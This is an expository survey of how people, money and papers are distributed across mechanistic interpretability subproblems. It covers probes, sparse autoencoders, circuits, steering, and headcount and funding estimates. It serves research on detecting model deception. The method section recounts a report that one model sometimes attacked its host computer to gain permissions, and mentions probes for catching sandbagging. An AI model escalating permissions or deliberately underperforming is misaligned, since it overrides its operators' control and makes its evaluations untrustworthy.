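# How research effort is distributed across mechanistic interpretability subproblems

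## The subproblems of mechanistic interpretability and how effort is measured

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a neural network computes by studying its internals. These networks are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers choose the data and the training procedure, but they do not write the rules the model ends up following. Those rules are encoded in billions of unlabelled numbers called weights, which training adjusts and then leaves fixed. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) describe the field's most ambitious goal as a complete specification of the network's computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode. They call this reverse engineering, which in practice means breaking a network into parts and describing what the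 parts do together. Much of the work aims only to explain a single behaviour or detect a single warning sign.

Nearly all of these models share one design, the transformer. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a long list of numbers, and revises that list layer by layer:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the list after layer $\ell$. The attention part brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms what is already there. Each part adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, so a researcher can ask what any one part contributed. A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input, and most of the methods below read or change them.

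### One question, followed through the methods

Suppose a user tells a model to lie and shows it the sentence "The city of Tokyo is in Japan." The model answers "False". To test whether the model knows that its answer is false, we need to define "know". A weak definition requires only that the activations carry information about whether the sentence is true. A stronger one also requires that the model use that information to produce the lie.

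Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, ran this experiment on several open models. Told to be truthful, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the right verdict on about 97 percent of plain affirmative statements. Told to deceive, it gave the right verdict on about 10 percent. They then looked inside with a probe, a small classifier trained on activations to predict whether a chosen property is present. Theirs was the usual kind, a logistic regression:

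$$P(\text{True} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Training finds a direction $w$ along which activations for "True" and "False" point opposite ways; $b$ is an offset, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. Long and colleagues fitted a probe at every layer and found that accuracy peaked near layer 14 in the Llama model and near layer 21 in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, regardless of which instruction the model had received.

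That suggests a yes, but their probe predicted the answer the model was about to give, which is the opposite of the truth when a model lies on command in a true-or-false task. The same ambiguity affects probes that researchers fit on honest conversations and then apply to dishonest ones. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that the true answer and the prescribed answer always coincide in the honest examples, so the fitting data can't show which one the probe has learned to read. If it has learned the prescribed answer and reads it correctly in 90 percent of the deceptive cases, it will score 10 percent as a truth detector. A researcher could mistake that score for evidence that the model has hidden or lost the truth. Fitting on a mixture of honest and deceptive contexts would at least include cases where the two answers differ.

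So the choice of label matters as much as the choice of classifier. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes probes that differ mainly in their labels. One learns to separate true statements from false ones, another learns to separate honest replies from deceptive ones, and another reads the activations after a follow-up question about whether the last answer was a lie. Accuracy also depends on model size. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) found that deception probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion weights, reached 70 to 80 percent accuracy above 7 billion, and passed 90 percent on versions of the larger models built for reasoning. They also repeatedly removed the direction a probe had found and fitted a new probe to what remained. Depending on the model, they counted between 20 and nearly 100 directions that encode deception, so deleting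 just one is unlikely to remove that information.

A probe requires the researcher to name the property in advance. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, does not. It is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features drawn from a large learned dictionary, where a feature is a property of the input or of the model's reasoning that the network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations. The motive is the superposition hypothesis: a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them share neurons, which is why single neurons so often respond to several unrelated things. In its standard form the training minimises

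$$\lVert h - Dz \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where $D$ is the dictionary and $z$ lists how strongly each feature is active. The left-hand term penalises a poor reconstruction of $h$. The other pushes most entries of $z$ to zero, so that each activation comes out as a short list. Long and colleagues took published dictionaries, with 16,384 features per layer for Gemma and about 128,000 for Llama, and compared the lists under each instruction. Truthful and neutral prompts gave similar ones. On statements about cities, the deceptive prompt shifted Llama's list sharply around layers 10 to 15, and a handful of features flipped consistently. Somebody still has to work out what those features stand for, and whether SAEs deliver what their inventors hoped is a matter of dispute. The wider family of sparse-feature methods includes transcoders, which imitate the computation of an MLP instead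 of reconstructing a single set of activations.

Neither instrument shows how the model gets from the fact to the word "False". Long and colleagues suspect that it keeps the fact and switches the word late in the computation, and they concede that their probes cannot prove it. For that one needs a circuit, a set of connected components inside a network that together carry out an identifiable computation. The basic tool is activation patching: swapping in activations from another run to see what changes. A researcher records the model's activations under the honest instruction, runs it again under the deceptive one, and overwrites a single component with its honest values. The effect of the component is

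$$s = M(\text{normal run}) - M(\text{run with the swap})$$

where $M$ might be the model's score for "False" minus its score for "True". A large $s$ means that this component matters to the lie. Repeating the test on the connections between components, and discarding those that make little difference, leaves a candidate circuit.

Such a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the behaviour, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Newer variants replace the model's MLPs with transcoders and trace the links between features, which are easier to interpret than whole components. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* to trace circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from the AI company Anthropic. Another study of the same model, on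 Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, addresses almost the same question as the Tokyo example. The researchers paired 129 two-choice questions with statements of harmful intent to investigate whether the model represents the correct answer while giving the wrong one, and whether it works through several steps in deciding to withhold the correct answer.

Steering tests a suspected cause by changing it: the researcher edits activations while the model runs and watches its behaviour. A common recipe averages the activations over honest answers, subtracts the average over dishonest ones, and adds a multiple of the resulting vector $v$:

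$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

If the Tokyo answer moves from "False" to "True" as $\alpha$ grows, the direction influences the lie, but the model may not normally use that direction to produce it. Feature labels also don't reliably predict what changing the features will do. The blog Astral Codex Ten recounts a case from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, which had sometimes attacked the computer it was running on to gain permissions. When researchers suppressed features that seemed to represent security risks and unsafe code, the model became more aggressive. According to the blog, this happened because those features had been part of the reasoning against the attack.

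Model diffing looks for what changed inside a model between two versions, such as before and after fine-tuning (further training on narrower data). To find where a model's lying came from, a researcher might run both versions on the same prompts, express their activations in a single SAE dictionary, and look for features that only the later version uses when it gives false answers. Barez and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can rotate an existing feature's direction, and that current dictionary methods cannot tell a rotated feature from a new one.

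Data attribution goes a step further back, to the training examples. One approach estimates how a behaviour $\phi$ would change if example $m$ counted slightly more in training:

$$\frac{d\phi}{dw_m} = -\nabla\phi^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \ell_m$$

Here $w_m$ is the weight given to the example, $\ell_m$ is the model's error on it, the gradients are taken with respect to the model's weights, and $H$ describes the curvature of the total training error around the trained model. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, applied approximations of this formula to the related problem of models that become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on wrong advice. After training on wrong career advice, their main model gave harmful replies about 45 percent of the time. They then retrained it with different fifths of the examples deleted. Deleting a random fifth made almost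 no difference, deleting the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40 percent, and deleting the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55 percent. The retraining makes these results persuasive, because an influence score alone is only a prediction.

A few more approaches complete the basic kit:

- Causal abstraction starts from a hypothesis drawn as a small diagram, say "check the fact, reverse it if told to lie, answer", and tests by swapping activations whether parts of the network play the role of each box.
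- The study of training dynamics follows a model through saved checkpoints to see when a mechanism forms, and whether it forms gradually or all at once.
- Parameter decomposition splits the weights, instead of the activations, into simpler pieces, ideally so that any one input needs only a few of them.
- Activation verbalisers are language models trained to describe another model's activations in plain English.

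### Three ways to divide the field

The list above divides the field by method. This division suits a textbook and is convenient for counting, because authors usually name their methods, but it groups together researchers with very different goals.

One can also divide the subproblems by whether they study weights, activations or training. Parameter decomposition is then almost the only subproblem under weights, while probes, SAEs and steering fall under activations, and data attribution and training dynamics fall under training. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses a related scheme, dividing the field into the study of features, circuits and universality, which is the question of whether the same features and circuits recur across models.

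The last way to divide the field is by purpose. Barez and colleagues distinguish six research orientations and say explicitly that one method can serve several. Pragmatic interpretability starts from a concrete safety problem and uses whatever method helps, even one that doesn't involve examining the model's internals, such as rewording the prompt. Ambitious interpretability aims for a complete or near-complete account of how a network works. The other four orientations are studying how mechanisms develop, trying to predict and control behaviour through training, training models to explain themselves, and automating the analysis.

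The paper by Long and colleagues shows how these choices affect a count. By object, it is about activations. By method, it belongs under both probes and SAEs, so a tally must count it twice, split it in half, or choose one. By purpose, it could go either way, since it offers material for lie detectors and also tries to explain where in the network the lie forms. The paper by Paulo and colleagues is even harder to place. Barez and colleagues reserve "mechanistic" for work that engages with a model's internals and supports a causal claim by intervening on them. That definition excludes data attribution, as well as probes that aren't followed up with an intervention. Rai and colleagues include any work that describes a model's internals. A stricter definition shrinks the total and raises the share of whatever remains, so a figure such as "20 percent of the field works on circuits" is hard to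 interpret without knowing how the field was defined.

### What counts as effort

No one has surveyed the whole field of mechanistic interpretability, so any claim about how its effort is divided relies on a proxy: people, money, computing power, papers or stated priorities.

Counting people is the most direct of these measures. A headcount gives the same weight to a professor who spends one afternoon a week on circuits and an engineer who works on them full-time, so careful estimates use full-time equivalents (FTE). One FTE is one person's full-time work for a year, or the same amount shared among several people. The data are hard to get because team pages list names but seldom show who works on which subproblem, and a researcher who trains SAEs to find circuits may not be able to divide their time clearly between the two.

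Funding is measured in a common unit, and grant-makers often publish what they give. But companies rarely break down their payrolls by research topic, so a tally of grants will overstate the subproblems popular with universities and charities and understate those pursued inside companies. Grants also tend to specify only a broad aim, so dividing the money among methods requires guesswork, and a sum promised this year may pay for work over the next three years. Adding funding to headcount would count some effort twice, since much of the money pays researchers.

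Measuring computing power can reveal effort that both of these can miss. A probe takes little computing beyond running the model and fitting a small classifier. Barez and colleagues report that training cross-layer transcoders, which span many layers, can take thousands of hours of processor time on a model with nine billion weights. Paulo and colleagues trained twelve models for each filtering experiment to average out chance. But a subproblem can use a lot of computing power with only two people working on it, and few groups report how much they used.

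Counting papers is the easiest way to measure effort, and for most of the field's history there is little other data. But the count gives *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which lists 27 authors, the same weight as *Caught in the Act*, which lists four. Weighting by number of authors helps a little, though it assumes that everyone listed on a paper spent equal time on it. The count also depends on which sources are searched. Anthropic publishes its circuit work on its own website, so a search of conference proceedings alone would miss much of it. Papers also appear months after the work they describe, and failed projects often produce none.

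Some laboratory work is never published as a conventional paper. The Mythos report is a system card, a document that a company issues with a new model, and it describes how researchers used probes, SAEs and activation verbalisers to examine that model before release. A bibliographic database would probably count none of this work, and would be even less likely to count monitoring tools that a company keeps private or approaches it tried and dropped. These omissions probably affect some methods more than others. Once a method becomes routine inside companies, it no longer makes for novel papers, so the number of papers about it can fall as its use spreads.

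Stated priorities, found in research agendas, job advertisements and lists of open problems such as the 2025 review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, can reveal some of that hidden work and show a change of direction sooner than papers do. But they record intentions, and a team may name five priorities and put nearly everyone on one of them. An organisation also has reasons to advertise the work that attracts recruits or reassures the public.

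These measures can give very different results even when each is accurate. For example, one team of ten people might spend a year on probes and publish twenty short papers, using hardly any computing power, while another team of ten spends the year training transcoders and publishes two papers. Probes would then account for half the effort measured by people, 91 percent measured by papers, and almost none measured by computing power.

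### Little-worked and neglected

A subproblem is little-worked if it receives a small measured share of effort, regardless of its importance. It is neglected if it receives less effort than its importance and prospects warrant, which is a judgement that can't be made from counts alone.

Researchers train SAEs mainly at three places in a transformer: the residual stream, the MLP outputs and the attention outputs. Barez and colleagues describe the attention outputs as the least studied of these. Whether they are also neglected depends on how much another researcher would add, which nobody has established. If the switch from "True" to "False" in the Tokyo example happens mostly in attention, better dictionaries for attention outputs could matter a good deal to lie detection, and a few more researchers might make a real difference. If those dictionaries recover nothing that a simple probe misses,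 the small share of effort is about right.

A subproblem can also be neglected when many people work on it, and this case is easier to overlook. Suppose fifty full-time equivalents work on deception probes, more than on any other subproblem in the field. Deception probes would still be neglected if companies came to rely on them to decide whether to release a model, and the probes could not yet distinguish whether an answer is true from whether the model was told to give it.

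## Estimates of people and money by subproblem

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third in an annual series, is the closest thing to a headcount of interpretability by subproblem. It sorts research from the year ending November 2025 into about 70 agendas, 14 of them in interpretability, and gives a rough range of full-time equivalents for most of the 70.

"Shallow" is a fair description, since the team spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information and had no special expertise in most of the subjects. It collected more than 3,000 links: preprints with "AI safety", "AI alignment" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, everything by about 120 known safety researchers, posts from the forums where many of them publish informally, other people's reading lists, and a year of Twitter. A language model first filtered and sorted the links, and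 the team then went through the results by hand. The review includes about 800 of them. Ten friends read the draft, and the team asked 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best.

A search like this favours work that presents itself as safety research. A linguist who traces a grammar circuit without mentioning safety would be included only through somebody's reading list or by being one of the 120. The review probably includes most of the published work on deception probes and a much smaller share of the work on how models represent syntax, so its total reflects what safety researchers count as interpretability.

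The headcounts are less reliable than the lists of papers. The review explains in detail how the team found and sorted papers but doesn't say how it estimated the FTE ranges, most of which look like round-number guesses. The paper lists have had errors too. A reader from AE Studio, which has an entry elsewhere in the review, complained that the titles of its three listed works were made up, though the links went to real papers. The entry now has the right titles.

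### Fourteen entries and their ranges

The interpretability section opens with a warning that it "isn't very conceptually clean". The warning is accurate because the categories are of different kinds. Reverse engineering is an aim, sparse coding is a method, lie detection is a target, and pragmatic interpretability is closer to an attitude. The team argues that tidier schemes exist but don't help much in describing what people are doing. In the table below, the FTE ranges and the numbers of listed works are Arb Research's, and the shares are calculated from those ranges.

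| Entry | FTEs | Share at midpoints | Possible share | Works listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | 100–200 | 23% | 12–41% | 33 |
| Sparse coding (SAEs and their relatives) | 50–100 | 11% | 6–23% | 44 |
| Monitoring concepts (mostly probes) | 50–100 | 11% | 6–23% | 11 |
| Activation engineering (steering) | 20–100 | 9% | 2–22% | 15 |
| Data attribution | 30–60 | 7% | 3–14% | 12 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 30–60 | 7% | 3–14% | 3 |
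| Other interpretability | 30–60 | 7% | 3–14% | 19 |
| Extracting latent knowledge | 20–40 | 5% | 2–10% | 9 |
| Lie and deception detectors | 10–50 | 5% | 1–12% | 11 |
| Learning dynamics (how structure forms in training) | 10–50 | 5% | 1–12% | 14 |
| Representation structure and geometry | 10–50 | 5% | 1–12% | 13 |
| Model diffing | 10–30 | 3% | 1–7% | 9 |
| Causal abstractions | 10–30 | 3% | 1–7% | 3 |
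| Human inductive biases (parallels with human learning) | 4 | 1% | 0.4–1% | 6 |
| **Total** | **384–934** | | | **202** |

The midpoints add up to 659 FTEs, of which reverse engineering has 150, or about 23 percent. That figure sounds more exact than it is. To find the lowest share that the ranges allow, put the entry in question at the bottom of its range and the other thirteen at the top:

$$\text{lowest share of } i = \frac{L_i}{L_i + \sum_{j \neq i} H_j}$$

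Here $L$ and $H$ are the low and high ends of each range. For reverse engineering, this gives a share of 100 / (100 + 734), or 12 percent. Using the high end for reverse engineering and the low ends for the other subproblems gives 200 / (200 + 284), or 41 percent. Sparse coding's share is 11 percent by midpoints, and the same calculation gives a range of 6 to 23 percent.

The share would reach those extremes only by an unlikely coincidence. If every value within a range were equally likely and the fourteen errors were independent, there would be a 90 percent chance that reverse engineering's share was between about 17 and 28 percent. But the errors are probably correlated, since the same small team made all the guesses and often had the same people in mind, so that range is probably too narrow.

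Some comparisons still hold. Reverse engineering has at least 100 FTEs and no other entry has more than 100, so on these figures it is the largest or tied for the largest. Sparse coding and concept monitoring, at 50 or more each, are both larger than model diffing and causal abstraction, at 30 or fewer each. Steering (20–100) and data attribution (30–60) can't be ranked, because either could be twice the size of the other.

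### Why the papers come out in a different order

Sparse coding ranks first by number of works rather than people, with 44 of the 202 listings against 33 for reverse engineering. The wide FTE ranges can't explain this reversal by themselves, because within them sparse coding can at most tie with reverse engineering. Double listing doesn't explain it either. Nine works appear under more than one of the fourteen headings, which adds ten surplus listings. Three of the nine are listed under reverse engineering and only one under sparse coding, so removing the repeats from both lists would widen the gap.

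The remaining difference is in publishing rates, or at least in how many papers the search found. At midpoints, sparse coding has about 0.6 listed works per FTE and reverse engineering about 0.2. Even in the least favourable case, where each has exactly 100 FTEs, sparse coding would still have the higher rate, at 0.44 compared with 0.33. One plausible reason is that research groups have released large sets of trained SAEs, so researchers can write papers using them without training their own, as Long and colleagues did. There are fewer such shortcuts for working out an algorithm inside a model.

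The counts depend slightly on how papers are classified. The sparse-coding list includes Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* and two papers on finding circuits made of sparse features, all of which could have been classified as reverse engineering. Moving them would leave 41 papers for sparse coding and 36 for reverse engineering. Reverse engineering would lead only if at least six papers were moved.

A count of works is badly misleading for pragmatic interpretability, because it suggests that almost nobody does this kind of work. The subproblem has three listings, the same number as causal abstraction, but its estimated range is two to three times as high. The review's companion website, in its entry on *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), names 47 different authors for the three works, 35 of whom worked on a single paper about auditing models for hidden objectives. Many of those 35 presumably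 spent most of the year on something else, so 47 is no better as a headcount than three.

### People who appear more than once

Counting people twice is a bigger problem than counting papers twice, because comparing titles only catches duplicate papers. Arb Research says that people and work can appear in several entries. The review lists Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, under five of the fourteen entries, and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic under three. It is unclear whether the FTE ranges divide such people between entries or count them in full each time.

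The entries for pragmatic interpretability and "other interpretability" may overlap completely. Both give a range of 30–60 people and list the same ten names in the same order. The ten include the philosopher David Chalmers and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, neither of whom obviously works on lightweight probing and steering. Somebody seems to have split one entry in two without changing the details. If both entries describe the same 30 to 60 people, the total for the fourteen falls to 354–874, and the midpoint share of reverse engineering rises slightly, to 24 percent.

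The ranking also depends on how subproblems are grouped. Concept monitoring, lie and deception detectors, and the extraction of latent knowledge are separate entries, but all three involve reading a property from a model's activations that its output may not show. Together they have 80–190 FTEs, with a midpoint of 135, not far behind reverse engineering. Including steering, which often uses the same directions in activation space, raises the midpoint to 195, well ahead of reverse engineering. The table therefore supports calling either reverse engineering or reading and adjusting activations the largest area about equally well, though neither has a majority of the field's people.

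The combined figure for detection should be lowered because its three entries overlap. They have 31 listings but only 26 different works, and those five repeats are half of all the repeats in the interpretability section. If the people overlap as much as the works do, the combined midpoint drops from 135 people to about 113.

The review lists *Caught in the Act*, by Boxo and colleagues, under both lie detection and latent knowledge. It lists the paper by Long and colleagues only under latent knowledge, so that paper's work with SAEs does not count toward sparse coding.

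Some work that most researchers would call interpretability falls outside the fourteen entries. The review has a separate group for using AI to solve alignment, which includes "AI explanations of AIs" (15–30 FTEs), where one model describes another's neurons or behaviour, and "LLM introspection training" (2–20), where models learn to explain their own computations. The latter includes activation oracles, a kind of activation verbaliser. Adding these two agendas raises the total to 401–984. The theory group has a small entry called heuristic explanations (1–10), which tries to give mechanistic explanations a mathematical basis, and steering has a second entry among the black-box methods, without a separate headcount. None of these additions is large compared with the width of the ranges, but a subproblem can look less studied than it is when the taxonomy places it elsewhere. For example, the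 interpretability section has no entry for activation verbalisers.

### Comparing the editions

Three annual editions ought to show how the mix has changed. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) used different entries, though, and spent about an hour on each. Some of its entries covered a single organisation where the 2025 edition has a whole agenda. The closest matches are these:

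| Subproblem | 2024 edition (FTEs) | 2025 edition (FTEs) |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic interpretability in general; reverse engineering in 2025 | 100+ | 100–200 |
| Sparse features | 10–50 | 50–100 |
| Causal abstraction | 1–10 | 10–30 |
| Steering | 10+? | 20–100 |
| Training dynamics (only the organisation Timaeus in 2024) | 10+? | 10–50 |
| AI explanations of AIs (only the organisation Transluce in 2024) | 6 | 15–30 |

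By the midpoints of the headcount ranges, work on sparse features grew by a factor of two and a half in a year, and work on causal abstraction more than tripled. But the two years' ranges meet at 50 for sparse features and at 10 for causal abstraction, so the figures are also consistent with no growth in either. No growth is too pessimistic a reading, but growth as fast as the midpoints imply is hard to believe when Arb Research estimates that the whole safety field grows around 20 percent a year. The 2025 edition has about 800 links, up from about 300 the year before. The team attributes the increase to a more thorough search and growth in the field, but the headcounts don't show how much each contributed.

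The 2023 edition is even less useful, because it gives only guesses of 80 people for ambitious interpretability and 15 to 20 for steering, and a question mark for causal abstraction and concept-based methods. Most entries that can be followed across the editions rise or stay roughly level, but the figure for interpretability work at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, fell from about 12 FTEs in 2023 to six in 2024. These comparisons are some evidence that interpretability grew, but very poor evidence about which parts grew fastest.

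There seems to be no 2026 edition as of early December 2026. The last one came out on 17 December 2025, so the next may not be due yet. When a reader offered to help with future versions, the reply in the comments was that the team was thinking of replacing the annual review with one that updates continuously.

### Headcounts by organisation

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) comes at the question from the other side, by listing organisations. For each one, McAleese looked at its team page, LinkedIn and recent publications, and then made what he calls an intuitive guess at its full-time equivalents. The result is about 600 FTEs in technical AI safety, at 67 active organisations, with growth of about 21 percent a year. Each organisation gets exactly one category. Ten have the label "interpretability":

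| Organisation | Founded | FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | 40 |
| Goodfire | 2024 | 29 |
| Transluce | 2024 | 15 |
| David Bau's research group | 2022 | 12 |
| Timaeus | 2023 | 8 |
| Max Tegmark's research group | 2022 | 5 |
| Tilde | 2024 | 5 |
| Guide Labs | 2024 | 4 |
| Simplex | 2024 | 2 |
| Decode Research | 2024 | 2 |
| **Total** | | **122** |

That is about a fifth of the technical field. It is also less than a third of 384, the lowest total in Arb's review. Arb's midpoint for interpretability alone, 659, is larger than McAleese's figure for all of technical AI safety. These estimates are too far apart to be measures of the same thing.

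Much of the difference comes from the one-label rule. Under it, all 40 people at Anthropic count as interpretability researchers, including those who study other aspects of safety, while none of the 30 at Google DeepMind do, because DeepMind is labeled "miscellaneous". Yet McAleese mentions DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team as an example of the staff he means to include. The UK AI Security Institute's 50 people count as evaluators, although the institute has published work on using probes to catch sandbagging (a model deliberately underperforming on a test), which Arb lists under two interpretability entries. EleutherAI and Cadenza Labs both do interpretability but are labeled "LLM safety".

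Universities account for more of the difference between the two estimates. McAleese lists a few academic groups, while Arb's ranges include any academic whose papers it found. For example, Arb names Yonatan Belinkov under reverse engineering, but McAleese's table doesn't include his group. A professor with four students, two of them working on circuits, should add two or three FTEs to an accurate count, and there may be dozens of such groups.

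McAleese's readers thought his numbers were too low. One said that DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. Another noticed that McAleese's new figures for earlier years were well above those he had published in 2022, inferred that each count misses people who are found later, and suggested that the true number might be 50 to 100 percent higher than the present estimate. McAleese replied that part of the change came from a simpler model, which gives every organisation its current staff for every year since its founding. Even if the reader was right, raising 122 by 50 to 100 percent gives 183 to 244, still well short of 384. The rest of the gap is presumably academics and people whom Arb counted more than once, but neither source gives the proportions.

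Because of the simpler model, McAleese's growth curve also can't show how the mix changed. It puts 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010, the year the company was founded, and he agreed with a reader that his total for 2015 was too high. The founding dates are more useful. Six of the ten interpretability organisations were founded in 2024, and they employ almost half of the people counted (57 of 122), although some of those people surely did similar work elsewhere first.

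A headcount by organisation gives a headcount by subproblem only for small organisations with a single agenda. Transluce builds AI systems that explain other AI systems. The 2024 edition of the Shallow review gave it six FTEs, McAleese gives it 15, and Arb's 2025 range for the agenda starts at 15, so the growth looks real. Timaeus, which studies how structure forms during training, has eight, and Simplex, which studies the geometry of representations, has two. Arb gives each of those subproblems 10–50. Either most of the people working on them are elsewhere, probably in universities, or the true figures are near the bottom of the ranges. The headcounts of Anthropic and Goodfire, which together make up 57 percent of the 122, can't be assigned to single subproblems because each organisation works on several.

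### What grant-makers ask for

In early 2025 Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), the largest charitable funder of AI safety research, invited applications in 21 research areas. In *A Call for AI Safety Research*, it expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months, and more if the applications were good enough. The call shows what research Open Philanthropy wanted more of, rather than what it was already funding.

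The accompanying guide, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), has seven areas that involve looking inside models:

- applications of white-box techniques (methods that use a model's internals)
- activation monitoring
- finding feature representations
- toy models for interpretability
- interpretability benchmarks
- white-box estimation of rare misbehaviour
- more transparent architectures

In its guide, Open Philanthropy starred the areas it was especially eager to support and put a dagger on those where it would set a high bar. It starred applications of white-box techniques and put a dagger on more transparent architectures, which are networks designed from the start to be easier to interpret. The other five got neither mark.

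In the terms of Arb's table, activation monitoring corresponds to probes, and finding feature representations corresponds to sparse coding and its possible successors. Circuits, model diffing, causal abstraction and data attribution don't appear in any of the 21 titles, though "applications of white-box techniques" could include any of them if the proposal has a practical aim. Reverse engineering has the most people in the headcounts, but Open Philanthropy's favourite interpretability topic was using existing tools. A funder may well avoid a topic because it thinks enough people already work on it, so we can't infer from the missing stars that Open Philanthropy considered reverse engineering unimportant.

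Seven of the 21 areas would not necessarily receive a third of the $40 million, or about $13 million, because Open Philanthropy set no quota by area when it announced the call. It welcomed proposals of very different sizes, from credits for running experiments on commercial models to seed money for new research organisations. One grant to start an organisation could exceed all the small grants in several other areas combined. A breakdown by subproblem would require assigning each grant the funder eventually made to a subproblem.

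Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, issued a much narrower call in 2026. According to a listing titled *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*, its pilot programme funds new methods to detect and mitigate deceptive behaviour in AI models, offering $300,000 to $1 million for projects lasting one to three years. Applications were open worldwide until 26 May 2026. An award could pay for anything from roughly one junior researcher for three years to a small team for one year. Arb puts lie and deception detection at 10–50 FTEs, so ten awards near the upper limit might make a visible difference to that subproblem, but if spread across all fourteen entries they would be too small to notice within the estimated ranges. This call is also the easiest to interpret, because nearly all the money should go to work on deception, whatever methods the winners choose.

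### Money with no subproblem attached

Grants already made are harder to sort by subproblem than calls for proposals. The 2024 edition of the Shallow review tried to record publicly announced funding for 2023 and 2024. It lists $737,000 for causal abstraction from Open Philanthropy, $700,050 for Timaeus and $74,000 for Simplex. It lists "Millions?" for sparse autoencoders, which had several times as many people as causal abstraction, and "Millions" for mechanistic interpretability in general. Exact figures exist where a charity funds one small group to pursue one agenda, but most of the people work elsewhere.

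Even an exact funding figure may cover an organisation's work on several agendas. The 2024 edition listed $2,642,273 for EleutherAI under interpretability, then assigned "some fraction" of the same sum to anomaly detection. Apollo Research's $4,885,349 covered both evaluations of deceptive behaviour and work on breaking networks into components. Splitting either sum by headcount would assume that an evaluator costs as much as an interpretability researcher and uses as much computing power. The 2025 edition dropped the funding estimates, and Arb Research says it doesn't collect public funding figures.

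The 2025 edition does name funders, and the names suggest which subproblems depend on whom. Open Philanthropy, under its old or new name, appears in six of the fourteen interpretability entries: sparse coding, steering, concept monitoring, lie detection, latent knowledge and representation geometry. Anthropic also appears in six, mostly the same ones. The review mentions only academic groups for data attribution. It mentions charitable funders for learning dynamics, namely the Survival and Flourishing Fund, EA Funds and the grant-making website Manifund. These lists come from the same two-hour effort as the headcounts and are surely incomplete. Anthropic's Roger Grosse is among the researchers named for data attribution, so the company evidently pays for some of it. If the pattern is roughly right, though, a change of mind at one large funder could affect probes, steering and sparse features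 at once but barely affect data attribution.

The public funders in those lists include the UK AI Security Institute, under lie detection, and the US National Science Foundation, under latent knowledge. The lists give no amount for either. The foundation also supports the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared computing service on which academics can run experiments inside large open models. This funding doesn't belong to any one subproblem, because academics can use the service for different kinds of work, such as patching activations or fitting probes. Dividing the money fairly among subproblems would require tracking what users do with the service.

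Venture capital is even harder to divide by subproblem. Investors in Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and services, buy a stake in the whole company. Its work appears in the 2024 edition under both sparse autoencoders and steering, and Arb Research names it as a funder of causal abstraction in 2025, so its 29 FTEs in McAleese's table cover at least three subproblems. A large investment in Goodfire is evidence that investors expect interpretability to have commercial uses, but it doesn't show which method they expect to work, and the company can change methods after receiving the money. Spending on the interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind is also hard to divide, because their budgets are part of much larger ones.

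Training programmes also affect how effort is distributed, by deciding what newcomers work on first. The best known is MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors for a few months, so its mix of projects depends heavily on who agrees to mentor. McAleese counts 20 FTEs at MATS, 30 at Apart Research, which runs short research competitions, and 10 at the London Initiative for Safe AI and related programmes, all labelled "miscellaneous". If half of these 60 FTEs worked on interpretability, the total of 122 would rise by about a quarter, but neither source gives the actual fraction.

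Even the size of these programmes is uncertain. McAleese's table at first had two rows for Apart Research, one with 10 FTEs and one with 40. He removed the duplicate after a reader pointed it out, and the figure is now 30. The 2024 edition of the Shallow review had put Apart at 1–10. The estimates vary partly because it's unclear who should count. A core team of a few people can organise weekend events for hundreds of volunteers, some of whom write a short paper on SAEs and never work on the subject again.

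## Publication counts and the change of methods since 2018

Headcounts of interpretability researchers go back only to 2023 and are too rough to show which parts of the field grew fastest. Papers are the only evidence that covers the whole period, and anyone can count them using their dates, titles and citations. However, they record what people published, which is not quite the same as what people worked on.

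### Probes first, then circuits

Researchers were fitting probes to language models well before anyone called such work mechanistic. Barez and colleagues trace the method to a series of papers that began in 2015 and date its best years to 2016–2019. In the early studies, researchers asked fairly simple questions, such as whether a layer's activations contain the length of a sentence or the grammatical category of a word. In 2018 Google researchers released BERT, a transformer that outperformed earlier models on many language tasks, and so many people studied its internals that this research became known as BERTology.

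One of the more ambitious examples is the structural probe that Hewitt and Manning introduced in 2019. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, describe it as a way to find the grammar of a whole sentence in a model's activations. The probe learns a matrix $B$ such that

$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2 \approx d(i,j)$$

where $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the activations for two words and $d(i,j)$ is the number of steps between them in the parse tree, the diagram of which words depend on which. If the same matrix gives the right distances for sentences it wasn't fitted on, the activations contain something close to the tree.

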